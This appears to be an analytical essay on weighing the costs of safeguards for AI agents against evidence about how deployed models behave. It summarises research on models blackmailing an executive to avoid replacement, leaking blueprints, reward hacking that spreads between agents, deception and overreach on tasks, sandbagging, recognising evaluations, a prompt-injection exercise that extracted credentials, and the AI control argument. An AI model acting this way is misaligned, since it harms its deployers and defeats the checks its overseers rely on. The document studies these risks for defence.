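If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, on a simple reading AI assistance contributes 0.8 of the increase. If safeguards reduced that contribution by a tenth, the pace would fall from 2 to 1.92, or by 4 percent, and Anthropic would lose about two weeks of progress in a year. That loss is probably large for a company racing its competitors, but bearable.

The estimate is uncertain enough to change this conclusion. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the pace was anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. At 1.1, Anthropic would lose less than three days a year to the same safeguards. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent the rest of the company's research.

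Outsiders cannot narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis could have helped outsiders estimate how much safeguards slow research, since human review could be one of the bottlenecks. METR saw nothing that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but research can accelerate and still be slower than it would be without safeguards.

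Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The employment study has a better comparison, between 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who kept their old tools. Output rose after adoption, and engineers later removed or reversed agents' code at the same rate as code they had written by hand. The engineers chose whether to adopt agents, so some of the difference may come from the engineers rather than the agents, but the benefit is probably real.

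Not everyone would count slower AI research as a loss. AP (2026) reported METR's findings as news of acceleration amid calls for a slowdown, some from Anthropic itself. If a safeguard delayed Anthropic's next model by two weeks, the company would lose time, but people who want a slowdown would see a small benefit. The retailer's customers, however, gain nothing from a slower repair to the checkout page.

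### Anthropic's argument for wider access

In its May 2026 account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic explains why it now routinely gives agents access that it would have "rejected out of hand" a year earlier. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, although greater capability and wider access mean that a failure could do more damage. Agents can also now do work that once required a person or a team, so withholding access means giving up more work than before. Anthropic concludes that the balance now strongly favours adoption, "as long as products can be made safe".

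An invented example shows how the decision can change.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly benefit of broad access | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Chance of a serious failure in a month | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Damage from a serious failure | $1 million | $4 million |
| Expected monthly loss | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The company should refuse broad access in the first year and grant it in the second, even though its expected loss has doubled. A company that follows Anthropic's reasoning correctly can therefore take on more risk than before.

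The reasoning also relies on the chance of failure, which is the number the company knows least about. If that chance is really 1 in 50 in the second year, the expected loss is $80,000 and the company should refuse. The company sees the benefit every day in finished work, but it may go years without learning that its estimate of the risk was wrong.

Some of the damage may also fall on outsiders who get none of the benefit, such as the organisations whose systems Claude entered during Anthropic's tests. A company that counts only its own losses will grant too much access. Anthropic both uses and sells agents, so it has a further reason to favour adoption.

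Still, Anthropic does not consider usefulness enough. It decided in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to be released, although it expects to release models with similar abilities more widely as defences improve. Its engineers also conclude that a hard limit on damage should come first, and that the agent can then work more freely within it. This approach doesn't depend on estimating the chance of failure. Usefulness is a much stronger argument for access within such a limit than for access to everything.

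### How much security employees will put up with

The cost formula assumes that people use safeguards as intended, but *The Compliance Budget* (2008), by Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham, gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. Employees weighed the effort against the benefit to themselves and the company, and would put up with only so much. The researchers compared this tolerance to a financial budget. Each rule uses up some of it, and once it runs out, people look for ways around the rules.

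Suppose an engineer at the retailer is willing to spend 20 minutes a day on security. Logging in and confirming their identity takes eight minutes, and other routines take six. The remaining six minutes are enough for 18 prompts from the agent at 20 seconds each. If the agent sends 40, the engineer may approve the rest without reading them or switch the prompts off. The people who designed the prompts may never learn that another team's login procedure had already taken eight of the 20 minutes.

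Past that point, the company still loses work to a safeguard but gets less protection from it. The recorded loss can even fall. If the agent refuses a task and the engineer pastes the code into a personal chatbot account, the work gets done and the refusal appears to have caused very little lost work. But the code has left the company, and neither the gateway nor the logs cover what happens to it.

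Some evidence from AI tools fits this account. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Some developers refused to join METR's study, evidently because they disliked working without AI even for pay, though some may have refused because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. People who feel this strongly have a motive to use an unapproved tool when the approved one is unavailable or too restricted. Neither finding measures how many employees do so.

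Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They seem to have shifted from checking each step to watching for signs that the agent has gone off course. Anthropic warns that this requires users to pay enough attention to notice those signs, and that it works less well when someone runs several agents at once.

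A company can try to make employees more willing to follow security rules by explaining the rules or punishing violations, but it will usually do better to demand less of employees. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic ran an exercise that tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt. The prompt's ordinary setup steps concealed a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. More approval prompts would have relied on the employee to catch something that had already fooled them. Blocking outgoing connections to unapproved addresses would have stopped the theft without taking any of the employee's time.

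## How deployed models have behaved

Safeguards cost the same whether or not an agent would ever have done harm, so a deployer has good reason to look at how models have behaved so far. The record is easy to misread because the same action can result from a mistake, compromise or hostile intent. Suppose the retailer finds that its agent has copied the customer database to an outside server. If the agent's reasoning shows that it thought the server was the company's backup, the copy was a mistake. If the agent had just read a bug report that told it to make the copy, the likely cause is compromise. To establish hostile intent, an investigator would need evidence that the agent knew the retailer would object and made the copy anyway, for some purpose of its own.

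Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns agents that knowingly broke a rule to finish an assigned task, which is more than a mistake but less than hostile intent. An employee who forges a signature to meet a deadline does something similar. This is misalignment, because nobody intended the agent to value the task above the rule. But it is weak evidence of scheming, since the agent was still trying to do the work its deployer wanted, or at least to appear to have done it.

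### Blackmail in a simulated office

The best-known evidence of something like hostile intent comes from Anthropic's June 2025 study, which is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an agent that read all of a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, Alex learned from the emails that the company would replace it later that day and that the executive behind the decision was having an affair. In a second scenario, a supposed competitor asked Alex for a military contractor's confidential blueprints.

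The researchers varied two possible motives. One was the threat of replacement, and the other was a conflict between the goal in Alex's instructions (usually to serve American interests) and the company's new direction. The table gives results for seven of the models, with each figure based on 100 samples.

| Model | Blackmail, with threat and conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaked blueprints, with conflict only |
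|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% | 44% |

The models' behavior differed widely, as did their apparent reasons. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in 80 percent of samples when its instructions gave it a conflicting goal, but almost never when it faced only the threat of replacement. Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail in both cases. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and a model leaked the blueprints in only one sample.

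Several models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then explained why they would do it anyway, so they had not misunderstood what they were doing. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96 percent of samples, and still did so in 37 percent when told directly not to use personal affairs as leverage.

But the scenarios were highly artificial. The researchers had revised them repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and they removed the honest alternatives. The emails implied, for example, that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody could reach the chief executive in time. The rates therefore measure how often a model misbehaved once it faced a dilemma with no harmless way to keep its goal. They don't show how often an office agent would face such a dilemma. If one session in a million presented one (an invented figure), a model with a 96 percent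 blackmail rate would blackmail someone about once in a million sessions.

The artificiality could also have made the models look better than they were. In another test, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the samples where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so this comparison doesn't establish what the model believed.

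Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the study. Claude models released since October 2025 score zero on the same test, although the scenario has been public long enough for developers to train against it. In the newer scenario with the overruled research agent, two of the twelve models acted covertly. The 2025 rates are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the study showed that ordinary training could produce a model that knowingly harms its deployer when given a motive.

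### A million coding tasks at Google

Google DeepMind's evidence comes from real work rather than scenarios built around a dilemma. Shah and Flynn report that a prototype monitor has reviewed a million coding-agent tasks after the fact, passing suspicious events to people. Google also classifies every flagged event using a list of threats based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' methods.

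Google DeepMind also told Axios that most of the flagged events came from misunderstanding or overeagerness rather than hostile intent. Google used the findings to build a live monitor for another of its agents, Gemini Spark. The monitor lets staff respond to problems such as accidental data deletion as they arise.

This is better evidence about everyday behaviour than any simulated office, but the announcement does not give the number of flagged events, and "the majority" could mean 51 percent or 99.9 percent. The remaining events were not necessarily hostile, because they could include false alarms, planted instructions and cases that nobody could resolve. The review supports the claim that overeager agents are a more common problem than hostile ones at Google, but it does not give a rate of hostile acts that another company could use in a risk calculation.

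Overeagerness also covers a wide range of behaviour. An agent might misjudge its task and tidy a folder nobody asked it to touch. It might also knowingly break a rule, for example by reading "do not change the payment settings" and changing them anyway because a test would otherwise fail. If a deployer labels both "overeager", the label doesn't show whether the agent knowingly broke a rule.

### Means, motive and opportunity

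METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a broader outside assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored their agents. METR assessed whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent might start a dozen copies of itself on idle servers and keep them working after its own task has ended.

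METR organised its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

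On means, the agents were strong where progress is easy to check, and could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills a lasting deception would require. On opportunity, the companies' monitoring had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

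METR collected incidents from developers' public reports and private disclosures and from its own tests. It rated each incident on separate scales for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and deceptiveness (such as lying to the user or erasing evidence). METR gave little weight to simulated demonstrations of misalignment such as the blackmail study.

Agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some egregious, to complete the task or appear to have completed it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

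This makes METR's conclusion about motive more plausible. An agent with no secret ambition might still start an unauthorised deployment because extra copies would help it finish a difficult job, just as an employee under pressure might borrow a colleague's password. The result could still be serious, because the company would have agents running that nobody knew about.

METR discloses limits on its independence. Each company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and could redact or anonymise details about itself. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR says it stands by its findings.

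The assessment also describes models that are now at least nine months old. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### Anthropic's argument, claim by claim

In August 2026, Anthropic published an argument about hostile behaviour by its models, covering Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model it calls Model 2. The danger is that a model could use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considered eight ways a model could do this, including sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code, corrupting training data for future models, and copying itself out of the company.

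As Mowshowitz explains, the argument excludes honest mistakes. A computation inside a model counts as misaligned only if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution. So a "low" rating does not mean an agent is unlikely to delete the wrong database by mistake.

Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it knows about from misalignment it does not. It then divides the unknown part into pervasive misalignment, which would show up across many kinds of input, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances. The risk from each kind is

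risk = *P* × *H* × *U*

where *P* is the probability that the misalignment exists, *H* is the harm to expect if it does, and *U* is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Adding the three products gives the total for the eight routes. Anthropic's claims supply ratings for most of the terms.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability (*P*) | Harm (*H*) | Share not prevented (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
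| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low, combined with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

The table leaves out Claim 1 because nearly everything in the table depends on it. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. The evidence is that they do badly when tested on whether they can reason without writing it down, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions and misbehave selectively. If the claim is right, the absence of detected plots is good evidence that there are none. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for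 now, but points out that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with such abilities might recognise. Anthropic lists the same possibility among the report's limitations and accepts that if Claim 1 fails, several other claims would fail too.

The expected loss from misalignment depends heavily on whether models can hide their aims. Suppose a developer assumes they cannot, and estimates that the probability of pervasive misalignment is 1 in 100 and that safeguards would prevent 70 percent of the harm. These invented figures give an expected loss of 0.3 percent of the worst case. If models can in fact hide their aims, the probability might be 1 in 10, and safeguards might prevent only 10 percent of the harm. The expected loss would then be 9 percent, thirty times as much, because the wrong assumption affected both the probability of misalignment and the estimate of how well safeguards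 work.

Claim 2 is that known misalignment does little expected harm. Anthropic argues that its models' observed misconduct, though concerning, came from trying too hard to do the assigned task. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a British government test in which agents took unauthorised actions online. Stokel-Walker describes the incident in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

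Anthropic gives four reasons for Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. First, earlier Claude models trained in similar ways did not turn out to have it. Second, when Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned, their misbehaviour was not subtle. Third, it thinks its normal training is unlikely to produce severe misalignment that stays hidden until deployment. Fourth, its alignment assessments, which give a model many chances to misbehave, found no sign of it. Anthropic became less sure of the second reason after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Mowshowitz agrees with the overall claim but doubts the assessments, partly because a dangerously misaligned model would have the most reason to behave well in them.

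Anthropic is less confident in Claim 4, about context-dependent misalignment, because a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances is less likely to do so during testing. For this claim, Anthropic relies on its general experience and on the number of things a model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects that the model could be one that misbehaves only when it is confident nobody is testing it, in which case good test results would provide little reassurance.

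Claim 5 is that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. For harm that Anthropic could reverse, the reasoning is that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them where Anthropic monitors, and that the monitoring would catch at least one, after which the company would fix the problem. If each attempt has an independent chance *d* of discovery, the chance of catching at least one in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ. With an invented *d* of 0.4, that chance is 40 percent for one attempt and 99 percent for ten. The argument is therefore strong for a model that keeps trying, but much weaker for one that waits for a good opportunity.

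In Claim 6, Anthropic says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz rejects even this, arguing that such misalignment would have escaped every check so far, so there is little reason to expect the remaining checks to stop it.

The last two claims cover what the formula leaves out. Claim 7 is that the list of eight routes is sufficient. Mowshowitz considers this one of the weakest claims, because a company that has answered eight listed dangers has not shown that it could handle a ninth. Claim 8 concerns a form of compromise in which people or AI systems deliberately engineer misalignment during training. Anthropic rates this risk as low because a hidden flaw would be hard to insert without detection and few people would have a motive to try.

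If accepted as stated, the claims about the eight routes would justify a "very low" rating, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. Its earlier report on Claude Mythos Preview had called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents for the change. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) says the company also walked back a letter to Congress that had blamed those incidents on a misconfiguration and denied that they showed misaligned goals. A developer's judgment of whether an event was a mistake or misalignment can evidently change within weeks, even when it has all the transcripts.

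### METR's review of the argument

METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence is unavailable for a model like Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff use.

METR's October verdict was more critical. Its best guess, given in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld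 from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company was examining their work. An assessor with more access might have found the safeguards better or worse than they appear in the report.

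METR and Anthropic thus agree on the risk rating but disagree about what supports it, which matters for the next model. If alignment training keeps the risk low, a more capable model with the same training should also be fairly safe. But if the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, every improvement in ability weakens the case for a low rating.

Models' abilities are also becoming harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and it saw no sign that progress had jumped above the existing trend. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities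 most relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. Skill at software doesn't guarantee skill at deception, and METR had found agents much weaker at stealth than at engineering. But an assessor who can't find the limits of a model's software skill will have trouble promising that its skill at deception is still much weaker.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

All of these assessments treat misconduct mostly as a property of a model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether it can also spread between agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid gave each agent a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong and rejected every correct solution. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular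 tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault.

In many of the experiments, agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' submissions. The record usually labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
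| In a team, with an empty record and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with a teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| Shown a cheat after an AI reviewer had ruled on it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The statement about acceptance caused much of the cheating. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they received it, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. Rejecting a cheat often failed to deter other agents. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. One explanation is that the record gave agents a method as well as permission, because no honest solution could pass the faulty test and the cheat showed how to pass it.

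Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent within three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

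Warnings from honest agents worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning. Cheating also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

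Models varied here as well. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. The experiments also used only one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so we can't tell from them how often such a cascade would start in a real company.

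The agents didn't need a hostile aim to break the rule, or a shared one for the cheating to spread. The same misconduct across many agents is therefore weaker evidence that they share an aim. If the retailer finds the same forbidden shortcut in the work of thirty agents, all thirty copies may have acquired an aim in training, or somebody may have accepted one bad change that the others copied. Withdrawing the model would be the right response to an aim acquired in training, but a copied shortcut may need only a corrected record and a fresh start for each agent.

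### When the instructions come from an outsider

Compromise is often easier to establish than hostile intent. In a compromise, the harmful instruction came from somebody else, so an investigator with the full transcript may be able to find it in the text the agent read. But the investigator can infer little from this about the model's own aims, because even a perfectly loyal agent can harm its deployer by following the wrong person's instructions.

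The two causes can also combine. In Anthropic's blueprint scenario, the models had no specific evidence that the message came from the rival company, but when their goal conflicted with their employer's, every model leaked the documents at least some of the time. With no conflict and no threat of replacement, the models almost never did what the outsider asked. A stranger who knew about such a conflict could have exploited it with a single email.

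### What a concealed motive would leave unobserved

In simulations, researchers have seen models knowingly harm a deployer to protect a goal. Companies and assessors have seen misunderstandings, overeager work and deception aimed at completing a task in real use, but this evidence includes no report of a deployed model secretly working against its deployer for a lasting aim of its own.

How much comfort to take from that depends on how visible such a model would be. Suppose a company reviews a million sessions and finds no hostile act. If its monitor would catch 80 percent of them, the true rate is probably below about 4 in a million, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. If the monitor would catch only 20 percent, the limit rises to 15 in a million. If it can't recognise a hostile act at all, the million clean sessions set no limit. (The catch rates are invented, and the calculation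 assumes that hostile acts are independent of one another.)

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, give a reason for optimism. Rogue behaviour became apparent and drew a fierce public reaction while agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. If agents get better at concealment gradually, the clumsy cases should come first and give people time to respond. That expectation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is biased because people catch only the agents that hid badly.

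Some hostile acts would also be recorded as ordinary errors, because sabotage can look like a mistake, especially where logs are incomplete. Anthropic had no monitoring record for the sub-agent that deleted other people's jobs, so it could not confirm that the deletion was a mistake. Sabotage is also harder to recognize when agents make many honest mistakes.

Good test results have a similar weakness. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on the tests that companies report. A model that has learned what examiners look for would get the same score as one with acceptable aims.

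Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse work than it could, is the hardest case to observe. Anthropic includes it among the eight routes in its report and concedes that it is inherently hard to detect. If the retailer's agent took a day to find a fault it could have found in an hour, the log would record a day of plausible searching in which every action was permitted.

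## When the assumption is warranted

The retailer has to set its agent's permissions today, although nobody can be sure whether a well-behaved model has hostile aims. Waiting for better evidence may not help, because a model that hid its aims well would not provide any. The retailer therefore needs a way to decide how far to plan for a danger it has no proof of.

### The AI control argument

The best-known argument for treating one's own model as an insider threat is in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris. They argue that a sufficiently capable model might be scheming and that current tests cannot rule this out, so developers should use safeguards that prevent unacceptable outcomes even if the model is scheming and tries to get around them.

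Companies that take security seriously already try to stay secure even with a few disloyal employees, because guaranteeing that everyone is loyal is too hard. An interviewer can't identify spies by asking applicants whether they are spies, because a spy will say no. *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (Shlegeris, 2025) recounts a second-hand story in which a senator asked Robert Gates, who ran the US Defense Department, whether he could guarantee that the department had no more moles. Gates answered that of course he couldn't.

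In this argument, alignment and control are two lines of defence, so a scheming model causes a catastrophe only if both fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training has a 10 percent chance of having produced a scheming model, and that safeguards would stop such a model 90 percent of the time. The chance of a catastrophe is then at most 1 percent.

In his February 2025 talk, Shlegeris said that the models of the time would cause no real trouble even if they schemed as hard as they could. They did not yet have the kind of access that a company would hesitate to give a person, but many agents now do. Anthropic's agents routinely have enough access to take down an internal service, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated for days on an unauthorised message board, according to Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*.

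The likelihood of scheming is still a matter of judgment. Redwood Research compared spies with scheming models. It guessed that there was an 80 percent chance of spies and a 25 percent chance of scheming models appearing before AI makes human workers obsolete, and put a question mark after both figures.

### What a test would have to show

The second step, that tests cannot rule out scheming, rests on a calculation in Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*. Behavioural red-teaming means searching, before release, for situations in which a model does something very bad. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance its model is scheming and wants to lower that estimate to about 1 percent. A clean test result lowers the estimate only if an innocent model is more likely to produce it than a scheming one. The table shows how much more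 likely it has to be.

| How many times likelier a clean result is from an innocent model | Chance of scheming after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 9 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 1.2% |

A test that is right 90 percent of the time for both scheming and non-scheming models has a likelihood ratio of only 9. Redwood Research thinks red-teaming might reach 2 but would struggle to reach 10, because a scheming model has a strong reason to behave well when someone may be testing it. A bad result can also be ambiguous, since a security hole in an agent's code may be just one of the inexplicable mistakes that models make. The developer then has to judge how alarming the result is while wanting to release the model.

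In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, Apollo Research expects the most capable models to recognise tests increasingly often, and *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) calls this a standing problem for behavioural tests of scheming. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* reports that models act about the same whether they believe they are in a test or in real use. This result is less reassuring because the automated detectors involved made errors that people found only by reading the transcripts.

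Greenblatt and Shlegeris knew of only one way to confidently rule out scheming without a research breakthrough, which was to show that a model wasn't capable of it. They considered GPT-4 incapable of scheming. That claim is much harder to make for current models, and METR's judgment that the risk from Anthropic's models is low already depends mainly on limits to their capabilities.

### A premise about cost

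Even if the first two steps are right, they don't establish the conclusion. No interview can rule out that the retailer's accountant is an embezzler either, but a company that guarded against every harm it couldn't exclude would have little time for its ordinary work. The argument also needs the premise that the safeguards' drawbacks are smaller than the harm they are likely to prevent. Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue that this is so, claiming that a careful developer could adopt strong safeguards and still get a lot of useful work from its models.

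The experience of Shlegeris, a leading advocate of AI control, shows why the premise matters. He wrote a simple agent that ran commands on his computer, and the first version asked him to press Enter before each one. He removed that safeguard because an agent that needed attention every five seconds was worthless to him. Later he asked the agent to work out how to connect to another machine. It connected, looked around and then, in what looks like ordinary overeagerness, decided on its own to reinstall the operating system, which left the machine unable to start.

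### The decision rule

A deployer can put the premise into a formula. It should adopt a safeguard when

*pLr* + *M* > *C*

where *p* is the chance in a year that the model deliberately causes serious harm, *L* is the resulting loss, and *r* is the fraction of that loss that the safeguard prevents. *M* is the yearly loss from mistakes and compromise that it also prevents, and *C* is its yearly cost, including the work that nobody gives to an agent because of it.

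Stewart (2010), in *Risk-informed decision support for assessing the costs and benefits*, uses a more detailed version to assess the protection of buildings, bridges and aircraft against terrorism. Because nobody can predict terrorist attacks reliably, Stewart recommends leaving the probability until last and calculating how high it would have to be for the measure to pay for itself. Here that break-even value is

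*p* = (*C* − *M*) / (*Lr*)

Suppose, with invented values, that a hostile act would cost $1 billion and that a safeguard costing $2 million a year would prevent half of that loss. If the safeguard has no other benefit, it breaks even when the yearly probability of a hostile act, *p*, is 0.4 percent. If it also prevents $1.5 million a year in losses from mistakes and compromise, it breaks even at 0.1 percent. If those additional savings, *M*, were above $2 million a year, the deployer should adopt the safeguard even if the model were certain to be loyal.

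The retailer's narrower credential is close to that last case. In the invented figures for its agent, the credential saves $9,500 a month by limiting compromise and only $950 by limiting hostile intent. So whatever the retailer believes about the agent's aims, it should adopt the credential unless the lost work is worth more than $9,500 a month. The insider assumption makes a difference only where *M* is smaller than *C*. For example, hiding the alarm rules from the agent does little about honest mistakes, so the retailer has to roughly estimate *p* before deciding whether the inconvenience is worthwhile.

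*r* also depends on the safeguards already in place. Stewart gives the example of a bridge with strengthened columns and girders, each with a 75 percent chance of preventing a collapse. Together they prevent about 94 percent of collapses. Adding surveillance that would foil half of all attacks raises this to about 97 percent, so *r* for the surveillance is about 3 percent rather than 50. With the same $1 billion loss and $2 million cost, and no other benefit, a monitor added to two such safeguards would break even only at *p* = 6.4 percent.

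A calculation like this can easily show that a safeguard is not worth adopting. Stewart reports that protecting most buildings against terrorism is often not cost-effective, and cites a study of security at a US naval college that found "a tiny benefit, at a very high cost".

### A probability nobody can measure

An article in Slate explains break-even analysis by comparison with a dangerous curve in a road. Engineers can count the accidents there each year and work out whether a crash barrier is worth its price. A deployer has no such count for hostile acts by its agent, so it must compare the break-even value with a guess.

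For one agent in one year, *p* is the chance that the model is hostile multiplied by the chance that a hostile model would cause the harm that year. Redwood Research's 25 percent figure cannot be used for *p*, because it concerns whether scheming models will appear at all over a period of years. If the two chances are 1 percent and 10 percent (again, invented figures), *p* is 0.1 percent, which is the break-even value when *M* is $1.5 million. Someone who put the chance of hostility at 5 percent would buy the safeguard and someone who put it at 0.1 percent would not, but no test available today could show which of them was right.

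Estimates of *r* are uncertain too. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think that if a developer estimates from its tests that the chance of catastrophe from scheming models is under 1 percent, the true chance is probably more like 5 to 20 percent, because the testers may have missed the best attack. A hostile model might also respond to a safeguard by trying a different attack, much as terrorists adapt to security measures.

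One way around an unknown *p* is to rate how difficult the attacker's best option would be to carry out, as Wyss, Clem and colleagues propose in *Risk-based cost-benefit analysis for security assessment problems*. With the broad credential, the retailer's agent could copy the customer database with one command. With the narrow one, it would have to get harmful code past a reviewer and wait for customers to use it. The retailer can see that this is harder without knowing whether the agent would ever try. But a difficulty rating doesn't show how much the retailer should pay for the improvement.

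### Ruin and harm to outsiders

The rule also treats a certain loss of $1 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion as equally bad. A company worth $500 million could survive losing $1 million every year, but a $1 billion loss would bankrupt it. After a recoverable loss, the company can also revise its estimate of *p* and tighten its safeguards. Stewart mentions a rough correction, doubling the value placed on lives when a risk is especially dreaded. Doubling the whole of *L* in the invented example halves the break-even probability from 0.4 to 0.2 percent. Stewart also accepts that people may find some risks unacceptable under any conditions, in which case no correction of this kind is enough. The sensible course is then to limit the possible damage first and apply the rule only to what remains.

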